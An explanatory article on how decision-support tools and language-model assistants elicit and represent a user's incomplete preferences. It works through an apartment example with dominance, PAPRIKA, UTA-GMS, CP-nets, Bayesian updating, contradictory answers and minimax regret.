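# Decision-support tools that model a user's preferences, and the risks of acting before those preferences are fully known

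## What does it mean for a model of someone's preferences to be incomplete?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions or presenting choices. Some decision-support tools do this interactively. The tool asks the user a query, such as "do you prefer B or C?", records what the answer implies, and chooses the next query based on what is still unknown. Researchers have designed such tools for choosing rental cars, houses and prenatal tests. Language-model assistants now do something similar when they ask a question or two before recommending a product or a trip.

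Decision-support tools nearly always stop learning about a user before they know all of the user's preferences. The resulting model is incomplete because it shows how the user would compare some options but not others. The missing comparisons sometimes determine which option the tool should choose, but not always. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms from economics and philosophy.

### Preferences as comparisons

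A preference relation is a collection of comparisons between pairs of options. In *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014) build preference relations from one comparison, "at least as good as". Someone who finds X at least as good as Y, but not Y at least as good as X, strictly prefers X. Someone who finds each at least as good as the other is indifferent between them.

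Economists usually assume that a preference relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then they find A at least as good as C. A tool can therefore infer a third comparison from two answers, without asking another question.

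Transitivity is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. A dealer can repeat this cycle of swaps indefinitely, taking 10 cents each time. Most elicitation tools assume transitivity but have to do without completeness, at least for a while.

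A ranking that is transitive but leaves some pairs of options unranked is a partial order. (Mathematicians reserve the term for rankings without ties, but a looser sense that allows ties fits people's preferences better.) A completion of a partial order fills in the missing comparisons without contradicting anything the user has said. There are usually many completions, and different ones can rank different options first.

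A completion can also take the form of a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Any two numbers can be compared, so a single utility function ranks every pair of options. A tool that stores only one utility function therefore cannot record which preferences are still unknown. To do that, it needs a less restrictive representation, such as a partial order or the set of all utility functions compatible with the user's answers.

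A tool may have no record of a preference that the user holds, and asking another question can fill the gap. The user may also have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good, which philosophers call incomparability. In that case, there is no preference for further questions to reveal.

The word "incomplete" fits the first case best. Salo and Hämäläinen use it in *Preference Programming*, a survey of methods that work with partial information. They chose it over "imprecise" because further statements from the user could, in principle, complete the model. They add that the statements the user has already made are not vague. For example, saying that one criterion matters at least half as much as another sets an exact limit, though it leaves a wide range of possibilities within it.

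### Four apartments

Suppose someone is choosing between four apartments. Each has a score from 0 to 10 on three criteria, and higher is always better, so a 9 for low rent means a cheap apartment.

| Apartment | Low rent | Short commute | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose also that an apartment's utility is a weighted sum of its scores, with each score multiplied by a weight that reflects how much the user cares about that criterion. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, but the tool does not have their values. With weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for quiet, apartment A has a utility of 4.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 6.4. C has 6.0, B 5.5 and D 3.6, so A is the best choice. For a user who cares mostly about the commute, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, B is best with 7.0, followed by C with 6.0, A with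 4.6 and D with 4.2. C has a utility of 6 under any weights because it scores 6 on every criterion.

Some comparisons hold whatever the weights are. B beats D by 1 point on rent, 4 on commute and 1 on quiet, and C beats D by 3, 1 and 3. The weighted total of these margins is positive under any weights, so no answer from the user could put D ahead of B or C. Decision analysts say that B and C dominate D. In Salo and Hämäläinen's definition, one option dominates another if its value is at least as high under every set of weights that the user's statements allow, and strictly higher under some. Before the user has said anything about the weights, checking for dominance means comparing the options on each criterion separately, since a user might in principle care about only one.

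A does not dominate D. A has much lower rent and is slightly quieter, but D has a shorter commute and scores higher than A if the commute weight exceeds the rent weight by more than one half. This does not change the choice, because a user with such weights would still do better with B or C.

A, B and C are unranked relative to one another because each beats each of the others on at least one criterion and loses on at least one. Any of the three could be the best apartment. A is best for a user who cares only about rent, B for one who cares only about the commute, and C for one who cares only about quiet.

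Before the first query, the tool has a partial order with just two comparisons, B above D and C above D. Leaving ties aside, eight full rankings of the four apartments agree with those comparisons, but weighted sums can produce only seven of them. The exception is C, B, D, A, because D ranks above A only if the commute weight is above one half, and C ranks above B only if it is below two fifths. The assumption that utility is a weighted sum therefore rules out one ranking before the user has answered any queries, which is fine if the assumption is true of the user.

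### From full utility functions to clarifying questions

The founders of decision analysis, which turned utility theory into a practical method, wanted a complete model of the decision maker's preferences. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, wrote that without a utility function "one cannot formally evaluate the alternatives". He divided an analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the options. He considered the third step the weakest because the theory was new and the procedures for applying it were not well developed.

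Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out those procedures at length in a 1976 textbook. For the standard forms of utility function, an analyst has to work out a separate function for each of *n* criteria, and then *n* constants that put the functions on a common scale. (In the apartment example, the scores serve as the separate functions, so only the constants are unknown.) This could work well with a willing subject. Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and obtained what appeared to be a reasonably good representation of her preferences between running short of blood and letting it go out of date. But that problem had only two criteria and one decision maker, who had a professional interest in the answer.

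In the 1980s researchers began to relax the requirement for exact numbers. *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) replaced each exact weight and score with a set of allowed values, an approach that became known as imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory, or ISMAUT. The method could also work backwards from a user's stated preference between two options to the weights that fit it.

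Two of the same researchers built the idea into ARIADNE, an interactive program for the US Office of Naval Research. In *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*, Sage and White (1984) explain that a user could give a weight as a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4, instead of an exact number. The program then computed which options dominated which and drew the result as a diagram. The user could pick an option from the diagram or go back and tighten the ranges. Sage and White did not want to make people quantify things to the point where it became "overly stressful". Even a loose range can be enough to choose between two options. For example, if apartment C is better than B whenever the user's commute weight is below 0.4, a user who knows the weight is in that range can choose C over B without working out the exact figure.

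Artificial intelligence researchers took up the problem around 2000, with more interest in automating the interview. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) described a program that starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions a person might have, which it can learn from earlier users. It updates the distribution after each answer and stops once the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation is small enough, even if the exact utility function is still unknown. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) used no probabilities. They kept the set of all utility functions that fit the answers and chose the option whose worst possible loss was smallest, a rule called minimax regret. Both groups combined asking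 and deciding in a single process, so the decision at hand determines which questions are worth asking.

The latest of these tools are assistants built on large language models. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is That Clear?* that users' first requests to these assistants are often underspecified, and the assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before recommending anything. It is hard to say how common this has become. Zheng and colleagues cite product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that the feature exists but not how often assistants use it. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), from a month earlier, describes clarifying behaviour as "scarce in practice". Unlike ARIADNE, such an assistant need not keep an explicit record of which comparisons its questions have settled.

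### Why elicitation stops early

One reason not to keep questioning the user until the model is complete is the number of comparisons required. Four apartments make six pairs, but 50 apartments make 1,225. Transitivity makes most of those comparisons unnecessary, but even the most efficient sorting method needs at least 215 in the worst case to rank 50 options. The problem is worse for products that the buyer can configure, because 20 yes-or-no features allow more than a million versions.

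Chajewska and colleagues' model for prenatal testing shows how quickly outcomes can multiply in a real decision. Each outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage, what the parents learn, and the chance of a later pregnancy. After removing impossible or very unlikely combinations, the researchers still had more than 70. The classic way to measure the utility of one outcome is the standard gamble. The interviewer asks whether the person would rather have that outcome for certain or take a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then varies the odds until the person's answer changes. At five questions per outcome, 70 outcomes would take 350 questions. If the utility function splits into a sum of smaller functions, the same problem needs only 27 numbers, but someone then has to check that the patient's preferences really split that way.

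People run out of patience well before a model of their preferences is complete. Chajewska and colleagues observe that people need training to answer questions about their preferences, that many still give inconsistent answers, and that few would use a tool that required an interview of several hours. They also note that answers are least reliable when people are nearly indifferent between the options. This weakens the case for asking more questions, since the last gains in precision have to come from those answers.

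Clinicians who found it took too long to elicit each patient's preferences often used a single "universal" utility function for everyone, which led to a uniform recommendation of prenatal testing for all women over 35. But when Chajewska and colleagues analysed the decision, they found that the best course depended heavily on the patient's own attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome.

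Answering each question also takes time and effort, which the tool has to weigh against how much the answer would improve its decision. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) makes this tradeoff explicit by treating elicitation as a sequence of decisions (a POMDP is a mathematical model of acting in steps under uncertainty). The model assigns each query a cost representing the user's mental effort and time, among other things. If the cost of learning a fact about the user outweighs the improvement in the decision, the tool can safely ignore that fact.

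Simulations suggest that the later queries are often the best ones to skip. Boutilier and colleagues tested their method on a car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers in the utility function. At the start, the worst-case loss from the recommended car was about 18% of the best achievable utility. With their better query strategies, it fell below 2% after 80 queries, and about 80 more brought it close to zero. The simulated users answered every query accurately, so results with real people would probably be worse. Even 80 questions is a lot to ask of someone renting a car. The researchers concede that 160 may be too many for ordinary consumer choices, but defend that number for high-stakes ones.

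*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same trade-off to a language-model assistant. The assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its eventual action, subtracts the burden on the user, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once. On a set of household tasks, again with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

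Choosing also requires less information than ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who knows they prefer one of five objects to all the others doesn't need to rank the remaining four. Similarly, the tool doesn't need to ask the apartment hunter about D, because D can never come first. C is worth 6 whatever the weights are, so the tool only has to establish whether A or B is worth more than 6 to this user and, if both are, which is worth more.

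## How does a tool record a user's answers and update its model?

Suppose the apartment hunter's first answer is that they prefer C to A. A tool can treat this as a fact about only those two apartments, or as evidence of how much the user cares about rent, commute and quiet, which bears on every other apartment too. A tool that infers more from each answer can ask fewer questions, but only if its assumptions about the user's preferences are right. The main types of preference model differ largely in how much they assume.

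### Graphs of comparisons

A tool that assumes only transitivity can store preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option the user likes less. The apartment graph starts with two arrows, from B to D and from C to D, which follow from dominance. The answer "C over A" adds a third. If the user then says they prefer A to B, the tool adds that arrow and infers two more by transitivity, from C to B and from A to D. The two answers have now settled all four pairs that dominance left open, and the full ranking is C, A, B, D.

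In general, an answer that puts X above Y also puts X and everything above it over Y and everything below it. Adding all the comparisons that follow produces the graph's transitive closure. The number of comparisons added depends on the answer. If the user had preferred B to A, the tool could rank A below both B and C, but it still couldn't compare B with C, or A with D.

*A new method for scoring additive multi‐attribute value models using pairwise rankings* (Hansen and Ombler, 2008) introduces PAPRIKA ("Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives"), a complete interview method built on implied comparisons. The user chooses between made-up options that differ on only two criteria. After each answer, the software works out which other questions the answer has settled and drops them.

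Suppose an apartment can only be good or poor on rent, commute and quiet. That allows eight possible apartments and 28 pairs. In 19 of the pairs, one apartment dominates the other. Three more are repeats, because choosing between low rent and a short commute is the same question whether both apartments are quiet or both are noisy. Six questions remain. If the user prefers a short commute to low rent, and low rent to quiet, then by transitivity they also prefer a short commute to quiet. They would also take a short commute plus quiet over low rent alone, and a short commute plus low rent over quiet alone. These two answers settle five of the six questions. The last question is whether the user prefers low rent and quiet together to a short commute alone, and the answer completes the ranking of all eight apartments.

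Besides transitivity, dropping the repeats requires that the value of a short commute not depend on how quiet the apartment is. This follows from PAPRIKA's assumption that utility is a sum of separate amounts for each criterion.

The savings are much greater in larger problems. Eight criteria with four levels each allow 65,536 options and more than two billion pairs, yet Hansen and Ombler estimated that a user would need to answer only about 95 two-criterion questions. 1000minds, the company they founded to sell the method, gives lower figures in *What is the PAPRIKA method?* for criteria with three or four levels each. The average is about 25 questions for four criteria, 42 for six and 60 for eight. In 14 simulated interviews with six criteria, the number ranged from 30 to 60, depending on the answers.

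Real interviews can be shorter still. The World Health Organization used PAPRIKA to help decide which antibiotic-resistant bacteria should be research priorities. Sati, Carrara and colleagues (2025) report in *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* that 79 experts weighed eight criteria against each other and answered a median of 43 questions.

PAPRIKA interviews usually end after the two-criterion questions. In the small example, that would leave open whether low rent and quiet together beat a short commute. The software then calculates a set of weights that fits the answers and uses it to rank all the options, including pairs whose order the answers didn't settle. 1000minds also shows a "possible range" for each option's score, which gives users some idea of how much is still uncertain.

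### Sets of compatible utility functions

If the tool assumes that utility is a weighted sum, "C over A" tells it something about apartments that nobody has mentioned. Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights on rent, commute and quiet. C is worth 6w₁ + 6w₂ + 6w₃ and A is worth 9w₁ + 3w₂ + 5w₃. If the user likes C at least as much as A, then

3w₂ + w₃ ≥ 3w₁.

This user will give up 3 points on rent to gain 3 on commute and 1 on quiet. Choosing an apartment with scores of (5, 7, 5) over one with scores of (8, 4, 4) involves the same trade. The calculation uses only the differences between scores, so the tool can infer that the user prefers the first apartment.

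The possible weights form a triangle. Each corner represents a user who cares about only one criterion. The answer "C over A" cuts straight across the triangle and removes the region around the rent corner, which is three eighths of the area. Each later answer makes another cut unless the earlier answers imply it.

To find out what follows from the weights that are left, the tool can use two relations that Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, defined for a method called UTA-GMS. X is necessarily preferred to Y if X's utility is at least as high as Y's under every compatible utility function. X is possibly preferred to Y if this is true under at least one. (Both definitions allow ties.)

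The tool doesn't have to check every function, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many. Instead it solves a linear program, which means finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression within limits that are also linear. Computers can do this quickly. To test for a necessary preference, the tool looks for the compatible function that is least favourable to X:

minimise U(X) − U(Y), subject to all the user's answers.

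If the smallest value of U(X) − U(Y) is zero or more, X is necessarily preferred to Y. The tool tests for a possible preference by checking whether the largest value of the same difference is zero or more. The smallest value of U(X) − U(Y) is the largest value of U(Y) − U(X) with the sign reversed, so one calculation tests both whether X is necessarily preferred to Y and whether Y is possibly preferred to X.

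The utility of apartment C minus that of apartment A is 3w₂ + w₃ − 3w₁. Before the user answers any questions, this difference ranges from −3, for someone who cares only about rent, to 3, for someone who cares only about the commute, so either apartment could be better. After the user chooses C, the minimum rises to zero and the preference for C becomes necessary. When the user states a strict preference, UTA-GMS adds a tiny margin to the constraint to rule out a tie. For A and D, the difference still ranges from −2 to 3, so the tool can't yet rank them.

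Each answer can remove utility functions from the set but never add any. A necessary preference holds under every function in the set, so it still holds after some are removed. A new preference becomes necessary when an answer removes the last function that contradicts it. A possible preference holds under at least one function, and it is lost if an answer removes the last such function. Answers can therefore only enlarge the necessary relation and shrink the possible one. Before the user answers any questions, the necessary relation is the same as dominance.

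Suppose the user next says they prefer C to B. This means the commute weight is at most two fifths. D can beat A only if the commute weight is above one half, so A is now necessarily preferred to D, even though the user's answer was about neither of them. A comparison graph with the same two answers would still leave A and D unranked.

That inference depends on assuming a weighted sum. UTA-GMS itself makes a weaker assumption. It gives each criterion its own function, which can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises, and adds the results. Going from 3 to 5 on commute might then be worth far more than going from 6 to 9, perhaps because a score of 3 means getting to work late. Under this assumption, "C over B" implies nothing about A and D. "C over A" no longer implies that (5, 7, 5) beats (8, 4, 4) either, because going from 5 to 8 on rent need not be worth the same as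 going from 6 to 9. Greco and colleagues wanted to avoid restricting the shape of the functions arbitrarily, but as a result the user may have to answer more questions.

Necessary preferences are transitive, so a tool can chain them together like edges in a graph. It can't chain possible preferences this way. Before the user answers any questions, D might be better than A, and A might be better than B, but D can't be better than B, because the weights that favour D over A are different from the ones that favour A over B.

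### CP-nets

Someone may prefer white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. A utility function that adds one number for the soup to another for the wine can't represent this, because white would need a higher number than red with fish soup and a lower one with vegetable soup. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) designed a model for such preferences. A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a diagram in which an arrow from soup to wine means the choice of soup can affect which wine the user prefers. Each variable has a table listing the user's preferences for each combination of values of the variables it depends on.

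The statements in these tables apply only when other things are equal. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing tables of about the same height, wood and price, not claiming that any round table would be better than any square one.

In their dinner example, the user prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

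1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

Dinners 2 and 3 have the same wine, so the preference for fish soup decides between them. The user would therefore rather have their favourite soup with the wrong wine than the other soup with the right one. This ranking comes from the structure of the network, in which a variable always takes priority over the variables that depend on it. The user never said that soup matters more to them than wine.

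A new answer fills in a row of a table, and one row can rank many pairs of products. If a product has 20 yes-or-no features and the user wants the first feature whatever the others are, that answer ranks 524,288 pairs.

But these statements don't cover trade-offs. "Lower rent is better, other things equal" and the matching statements for commute and quiet establish only that B and C rank above D, which is the same ranking that dominance gives. The CP-net also can't store the answer "C over A", because those two apartments differ on all three criteria.

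Finding the best option is easy in a CP-net without circular dependencies. The tool starts with the variables that don't depend on anything, picks the preferred value of each, and then works down through the variables that depend on them. Testing whether one given option dominates another can be much harder. The tool has to find a chain of single changes from the worse option to the better one, in which the user would consider every change an improvement. One such chain starts at vegetable soup with white wine, switches to red wine, then to fish soup, then back to white wine. The wine changes twice, so the tool can't just count the differences between the two dinners.

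With yes-or-no variables, the test is fast if the network is a simple tree. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) proves that the test is NP-hard even for some networks where no variable depends on more than three others, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) showed that the test is PSPACE-complete for networks in general, which computer scientists believe makes it harder still. Their proof links the test to automated planning, where a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal.

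Goldsmith and colleagues studied general networks, which allow circular dependencies, because networks without them cannot represent some ordinary preferences. For example, a diner might prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also prefer meat with red wine and fish with white. Each choice depends on the other. These preferences are consistent, but some other circular networks imply that an option is better than itself.

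*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) makes dominance tests easy by adding numbers to the tables. An option's utility is the sum of one number from each table, so the tool can compare two options by comparing their sums. This also settles trade-offs, but the tool has to get the numbers from the user.

### Probability distributions

Sets of utility functions can show that a comparison is unsettled, but not which option is more likely to be preferred. A pairwise winning index can add this information by measuring the share of compatible models in which one option beats another. *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices* (2021) uses these indices to give each option an overall score. Before any queries, C beats A under five eighths of the possible weights, and A beats D under seven eighths. UTA-GMS would treat both pairs as unsettled.

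These fractions treat all weights as equally likely. Chajewska and colleagues' program instead starts with probabilities learned from earlier users and updates them using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each utility function by the chance that someone with that function would give the user's answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three types of apartment hunter, and that half of earlier users cared most about rent, 30% about the commute and 20% about quiet. Suppose also that people's answers match their true preferences 90% of the time. A new user says they prefer C to A.

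| Type of user | Weights (rent, commute, quiet) | Best apartment | Probability before | Chance of answering "C over A" | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Commute | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | B | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Quiet | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | C | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, so the tool divides each by 0.50. The user now most likely belongs to the commute type, whose best apartment is B, even though the answer didn't mention B. The rent type is still possible, because the user might have made a mistake.

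The result depends heavily on what the tool assumes about users' mistakes. Many researchers use a logistic model, in which mistakes are more common when the options are closer in utility. A rent-type user gets 6.4 from A and 6.0 from C, so a standard version of this model gives that user about a 40% chance, rather than 10%, of choosing C. The same answer would then lower the probability of the rent type only from 0.50 to 0.35. A tool that assumes people are more reliable than they are will become confident too quickly.

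### What each model can express

The table below shows whether each model can store some of the things a user might want to tell it.

| Statement | Comparison graph | Set of additive utility functions | CP-net | Probability distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I prefer C to A" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "White wine with fish soup, red with vegetable" | Only dinner by dinner | No | Yes | Only if some of the functions are not additive |
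| "I prefer C to A by more than I prefer B to D" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I prefer C to A, but I'm not sure" | No | Only with added confidence levels | No | Yes |

A comparison graph can store almost any ranking because it assumes little about the user's reasons. For the same reason, it can't use the user's past answers to rank an apartment that comes on the market tomorrow. The other models can, but each rules out some preferences that a person could reasonably have.

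In their basic forms, none of these models can record incomparability. If the user says "I can't compare these two", the graph will have no arrow between them, just as if the tool had never asked. A set of utility functions will contain some that favour each option, and a probability distribution will still give odds for which one the user prefers. The terminology can add to the confusion, because Greco and colleagues call two options "incomparable" whenever neither is necessarily preferred to the other, even if one more answer would rank them. A tool that needs to distinguish options the user can't compare from options it can't yet rank has to record the user's answer separately.

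### Contradictory answers

Even experts often contradict themselves. The WHO survey repeated two questions for each participant. Only 63% of the experts gave the same answer both times on both questions, while 23% changed one answer and 14% changed both. The final ranking stayed much the same when Sati and colleagues left out the experts who had changed both answers. But that ranking averaged the views of dozens of people, so individual mistakes could cancel out, whereas a tool that advises one person has no other people's answers to offset that person's mistakes.

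PAPRIKA would not have revealed these inconsistencies without the repeated questions. It never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, so its record of the user's preferences is always consistent. If an early answer is wrong, PAPRIKA will treat everything that follows from it as settled.

When a tool does receive contradictory answers, the effect depends on its model. In a comparison graph, they create a loop, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. In a set of utility functions, they leave the set empty. The set can be empty even when the graph has no loop. Suppose the apartment hunter prefers C to B and D to A. The graph has no loop and ranks the apartments C, B, D, A. But the set is empty, because this is the only ranking consistent with dominance that no weights can produce.

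This user may have made no mistake. If they find any commute score below 5 almost unbearable, A is the worst apartment for them and their answers make sense. UTA-GMS, with its more flexible functions, could represent this ranking. Greco and colleagues list several possible reasons for an empty set: the user's preferences don't fit the model, the user made an error, or the answers conflict because the user's preferences are unstable or depend on something outside the criteria. The empty set doesn't show which reason applies.

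The program can work out which answers conflict, though. Greco and colleagues give each answer a switch that removes its constraint when set to 1 and keeps it when set to 0. The program then looks for the smallest number of switches that must be set to 1 for at least one utility function to fit the remaining answers. There may be more than one solution, so after finding one, the program excludes it and searches again. For the apartment hunter, it would find two, because removing either answer is enough. It would then show both to the user, who decides which answer to withdraw.

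In Greco and colleagues' example, a fictional chief executive hiring a sales manager ranks four candidates he has interviewed, then adds two he hasn't met. The new ranking doesn't fit any additive utility function, and the software identifies two statements that can't both be kept. One of them involves a candidate he never interviewed, so he removes that candidate from the ranking. A user can instead keep all the answers and accept a limited amount of error, but then the model will not reproduce everything they said. The method also lets users mark some answers as more certain than others, and works out which preferences follow from the most certain answers alone.

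A wrong answer can do more damage when it doesn't cause a contradiction. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that A is slightly better for them than C, but they choose C by mistake. The tool adds the constraint 3w₂ + w₃ ≥ 3w₁, which the true weights don't satisfy, because 1.1 is less than 1.5. Many other weights do satisfy it, so the mistake causes no contradiction. Later answers can only shrink the set of possible weights, so the true weights stay excluded.

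*Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) gives a similar example with sandwiches. It also points out that a common way of choosing questions guarantees that the set will never become empty. This method is efficient, but the tool may never detect wrong answers.

A probability distribution avoids this problem because it never rules anything out, as long as the tool allows for mistakes. But it can hide contradictions in a different way. Suppose the user in the earlier table, who chose C over A, gets the same question again and chooses A. The three probabilities go back from 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36 to exactly 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, as if the user had never answered either question. Adam and Destercke argue that the rescaling in Bayes' rule prevents a tool from detecting inconsistency. This is slightly too strong, because the second answer had a probability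 of only 0.18 under the model, and a tool could track how often it gets such surprising answers. It would have to store that record separately, since the distribution doesn't contain it.

Adam and Destercke propose a compromise between sets and probabilities, based on possibility theory. Each combination of weights has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, starting at 1. The tool attaches a level of confidence to each answer. If the confidence is 0.7, the tool multiplies the degree of possibility by 0.3 for weights that conflict with the answer and leaves the rest unchanged. With a confidence of 1, the method is the same as removing the conflicting weights from a set. The researchers also test other ways of combining answers.

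Unlike a tool that uses Bayes' rule, this one doesn't rescale the results. Suppose it has a confidence of 0.7 in both "C over B" and "D over A". Weights that agree with only one of these answers get a degree of 0.3, and weights that agree with neither get 0.09. No weights agree with both, so the highest degree is 0.3. Adam and Destercke measure inconsistency as the distance between the highest degree and 1, which here is 0.7. This indicates a serious conflict, but the tool hasn't ruled out either side, and later answers can still favour one or the other.

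In 200 simulations of the method with 30 options and four criteria, the simulated users answered correctly 70% of the time and at random the rest of the time. After at most 15 questions, the ordinary set-based method recommended an option that was on average 0.105 worse than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average loss fell to 0.081 with a confidence of 0.9 in each answer, and to 0.044 with a confidence of 0.7. Lowering the confidence to 0.5 made almost no further difference. When the user's answers are all correct, however, lower confidence makes the tool take longer to narrow down the possibilities.

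The method also detected cases where the model was wrong. In one test, the simulated users judged each option mainly by its worst score, while the tool assumed a weighted sum. The measure of inconsistency rose clearly, as it did for users who answered entirely at random. It took longer to rise when the way users actually judged options was close to a weighted sum. High inconsistency therefore indicates a problem with the answers or the model, but doesn't show which.

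Some of the improvement in the first test may come from stopping early. The simulation ended as soon as the tool detected an inconsistency, whereas the ordinary method could not detect one and kept going, sometimes getting further from the user's true preferences. Adam and Destercke did not test any way of repairing the model after a conflict. A tool that uses their method would still have to ask the user which answer to withdraw, as UTA-GMS does.

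## When can a tool recommend something before it knows everything?

Suppose the apartment hunter says they prefer C to A, and then that they prefer B to C. By transitivity they also prefer B to A, and B dominates D, so B is the best apartment under every completion of their preferences. The tool can therefore recommend B even though it still can't rank A and D.

To recognise this case, the tool only has to find one option that is necessarily preferred to each of the others. Checking a candidate takes three comparisons if there are four apartments and 49 if there are fifty, and the tool doesn't have to rank any other pairs. The conclusion about B also depends on fewer assumptions than most, because it would hold even if the user's utility were not a weighted sum, as long as their preferences are transitive and they never prefer a lower score to a higher one.

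### Necessary and possible winners

Voting theorists have studied the same problem for groups. When some ballots are missing or only partly filled in, a necessary winner is a candidate who wins no matter how the voters complete them. A possible winner is a candidate who wins for at least one way of completing them.

Suppose seven friends each vote for one restaurant. If four have already picked the Thai restaurant, it is a necessary winner and the other three needn't vote. If three have picked Thai, two have picked Indian and two haven't voted, both restaurants are possible winners, because the last two votes could put Indian ahead by four to three, but a restaurant with no votes at that point can't win.

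Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Preference aggregation and elicitation*, extend these definitions to voters who find some options incomparable. When a voter's comparison of two options is unknown, the researchers consider every way the voter might settle it, including by declaring the options incomparable. An option wins if no other option beats it, so there can be several winners. Elicitation can end when every possible winner is also a necessary winner.

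*Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) describes work on elections in which the organiser knows every voter's preferences but not how much each vote counts. In the apartment problem, rent, commute and quiet are like the voters, and the user's unknown weights determine how much each vote counts.

A possible winner has to beat all its rivals under the same completion of the user's preferences. Suppose a fifth apartment scores 7 for rent, 5 for commute and 4 for quiet. It is possibly preferred to each of the other four, but it can never be the best, because it beats A only if the user weights the commute more than rent, and it beats C only if they weight rent more than the commute.

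When a tool models one user's preferences as a weighted sum, a single linear program can test whether an option is a possible winner. The same test can be much harder for elections. Pini and colleagues showed that under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers their votes, testing for a possible winner is NP-complete and testing for a necessary winner is coNP-complete. No known method is fast in every case for either test. Even producing a list that includes every possible winner and is less than, say, ten times as long as necessary is NP-hard.

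Waiting for a necessary winner can also take many answers. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, describe an earlier scheme that asked voters for their next favourite in rounds until the winner was certain. In tests with up to 30 voters and 50 options, the scheme reduced the number of options voters had to rank by up to 10 to 40%.

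### Choosing when no option is certain to be best

When the user has given only one answer, "C over A", B scores higher than C under some of the remaining weights and lower under others, so the tool can't be sure which is best.

The tool could show the user every apartment that might still be best and let them choose. Before the user answers any questions, the list is A, B and C. After they say they prefer C to A, it is B and C. The tool doesn't need probabilities to make the list, and the scale of each utility function doesn't matter, because the list depends only on how each function ranks the apartments. But a list isn't a recommendation, and with hundreds of products it may be too long to help.

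The list of possible winners can also leave out a good compromise. Lu and Boutilier construct an election in which each voter gives one point to each of their top two candidates. In one version, 21 ballots are incomplete. Candidate b will get 20 points however the voters complete them, and either a or c will get at least 21, so b can't win. But a could get as few as 10 while c gets 31, or the other way round. If someone had to pick a winner now, a or c could end up 21 points below the best score, but b could end up at most 11 below.

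Minimax regret favours b for this reason. To apply the rule to a single user, let U be the set of compatible utility functions. The most that the user could lose by taking option x instead of option y is

R(x, y) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)].

The maximum regret of x is its largest possible loss against any alternative:

MR(x) = max over all y of R(x, y).

The tool recommends the option with the smallest MR(x). Computing each R(x, y) takes one linear program, which also tests whether x is necessarily preferred to y, because that holds exactly when R(x, y) is zero or less. Minimax regret, the smallest MR(x), is therefore zero exactly when some option is best, or tied for best, under every completion.

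A comparison graph doesn't contain enough information for this calculation. Boutilier and colleagues point out that knowing the user may prefer one option to another doesn't show how much they would lose by getting the wrong one.

A tool with a probability distribution over utility functions can instead choose the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(x) = sum over u of p(u) × u(x).

Chajewska and colleagues' program uses this rule. The tool can find the best option by treating the average of all the utility functions as the user's own. If the utility functions are weighted sums, the tool needs only the average weights.

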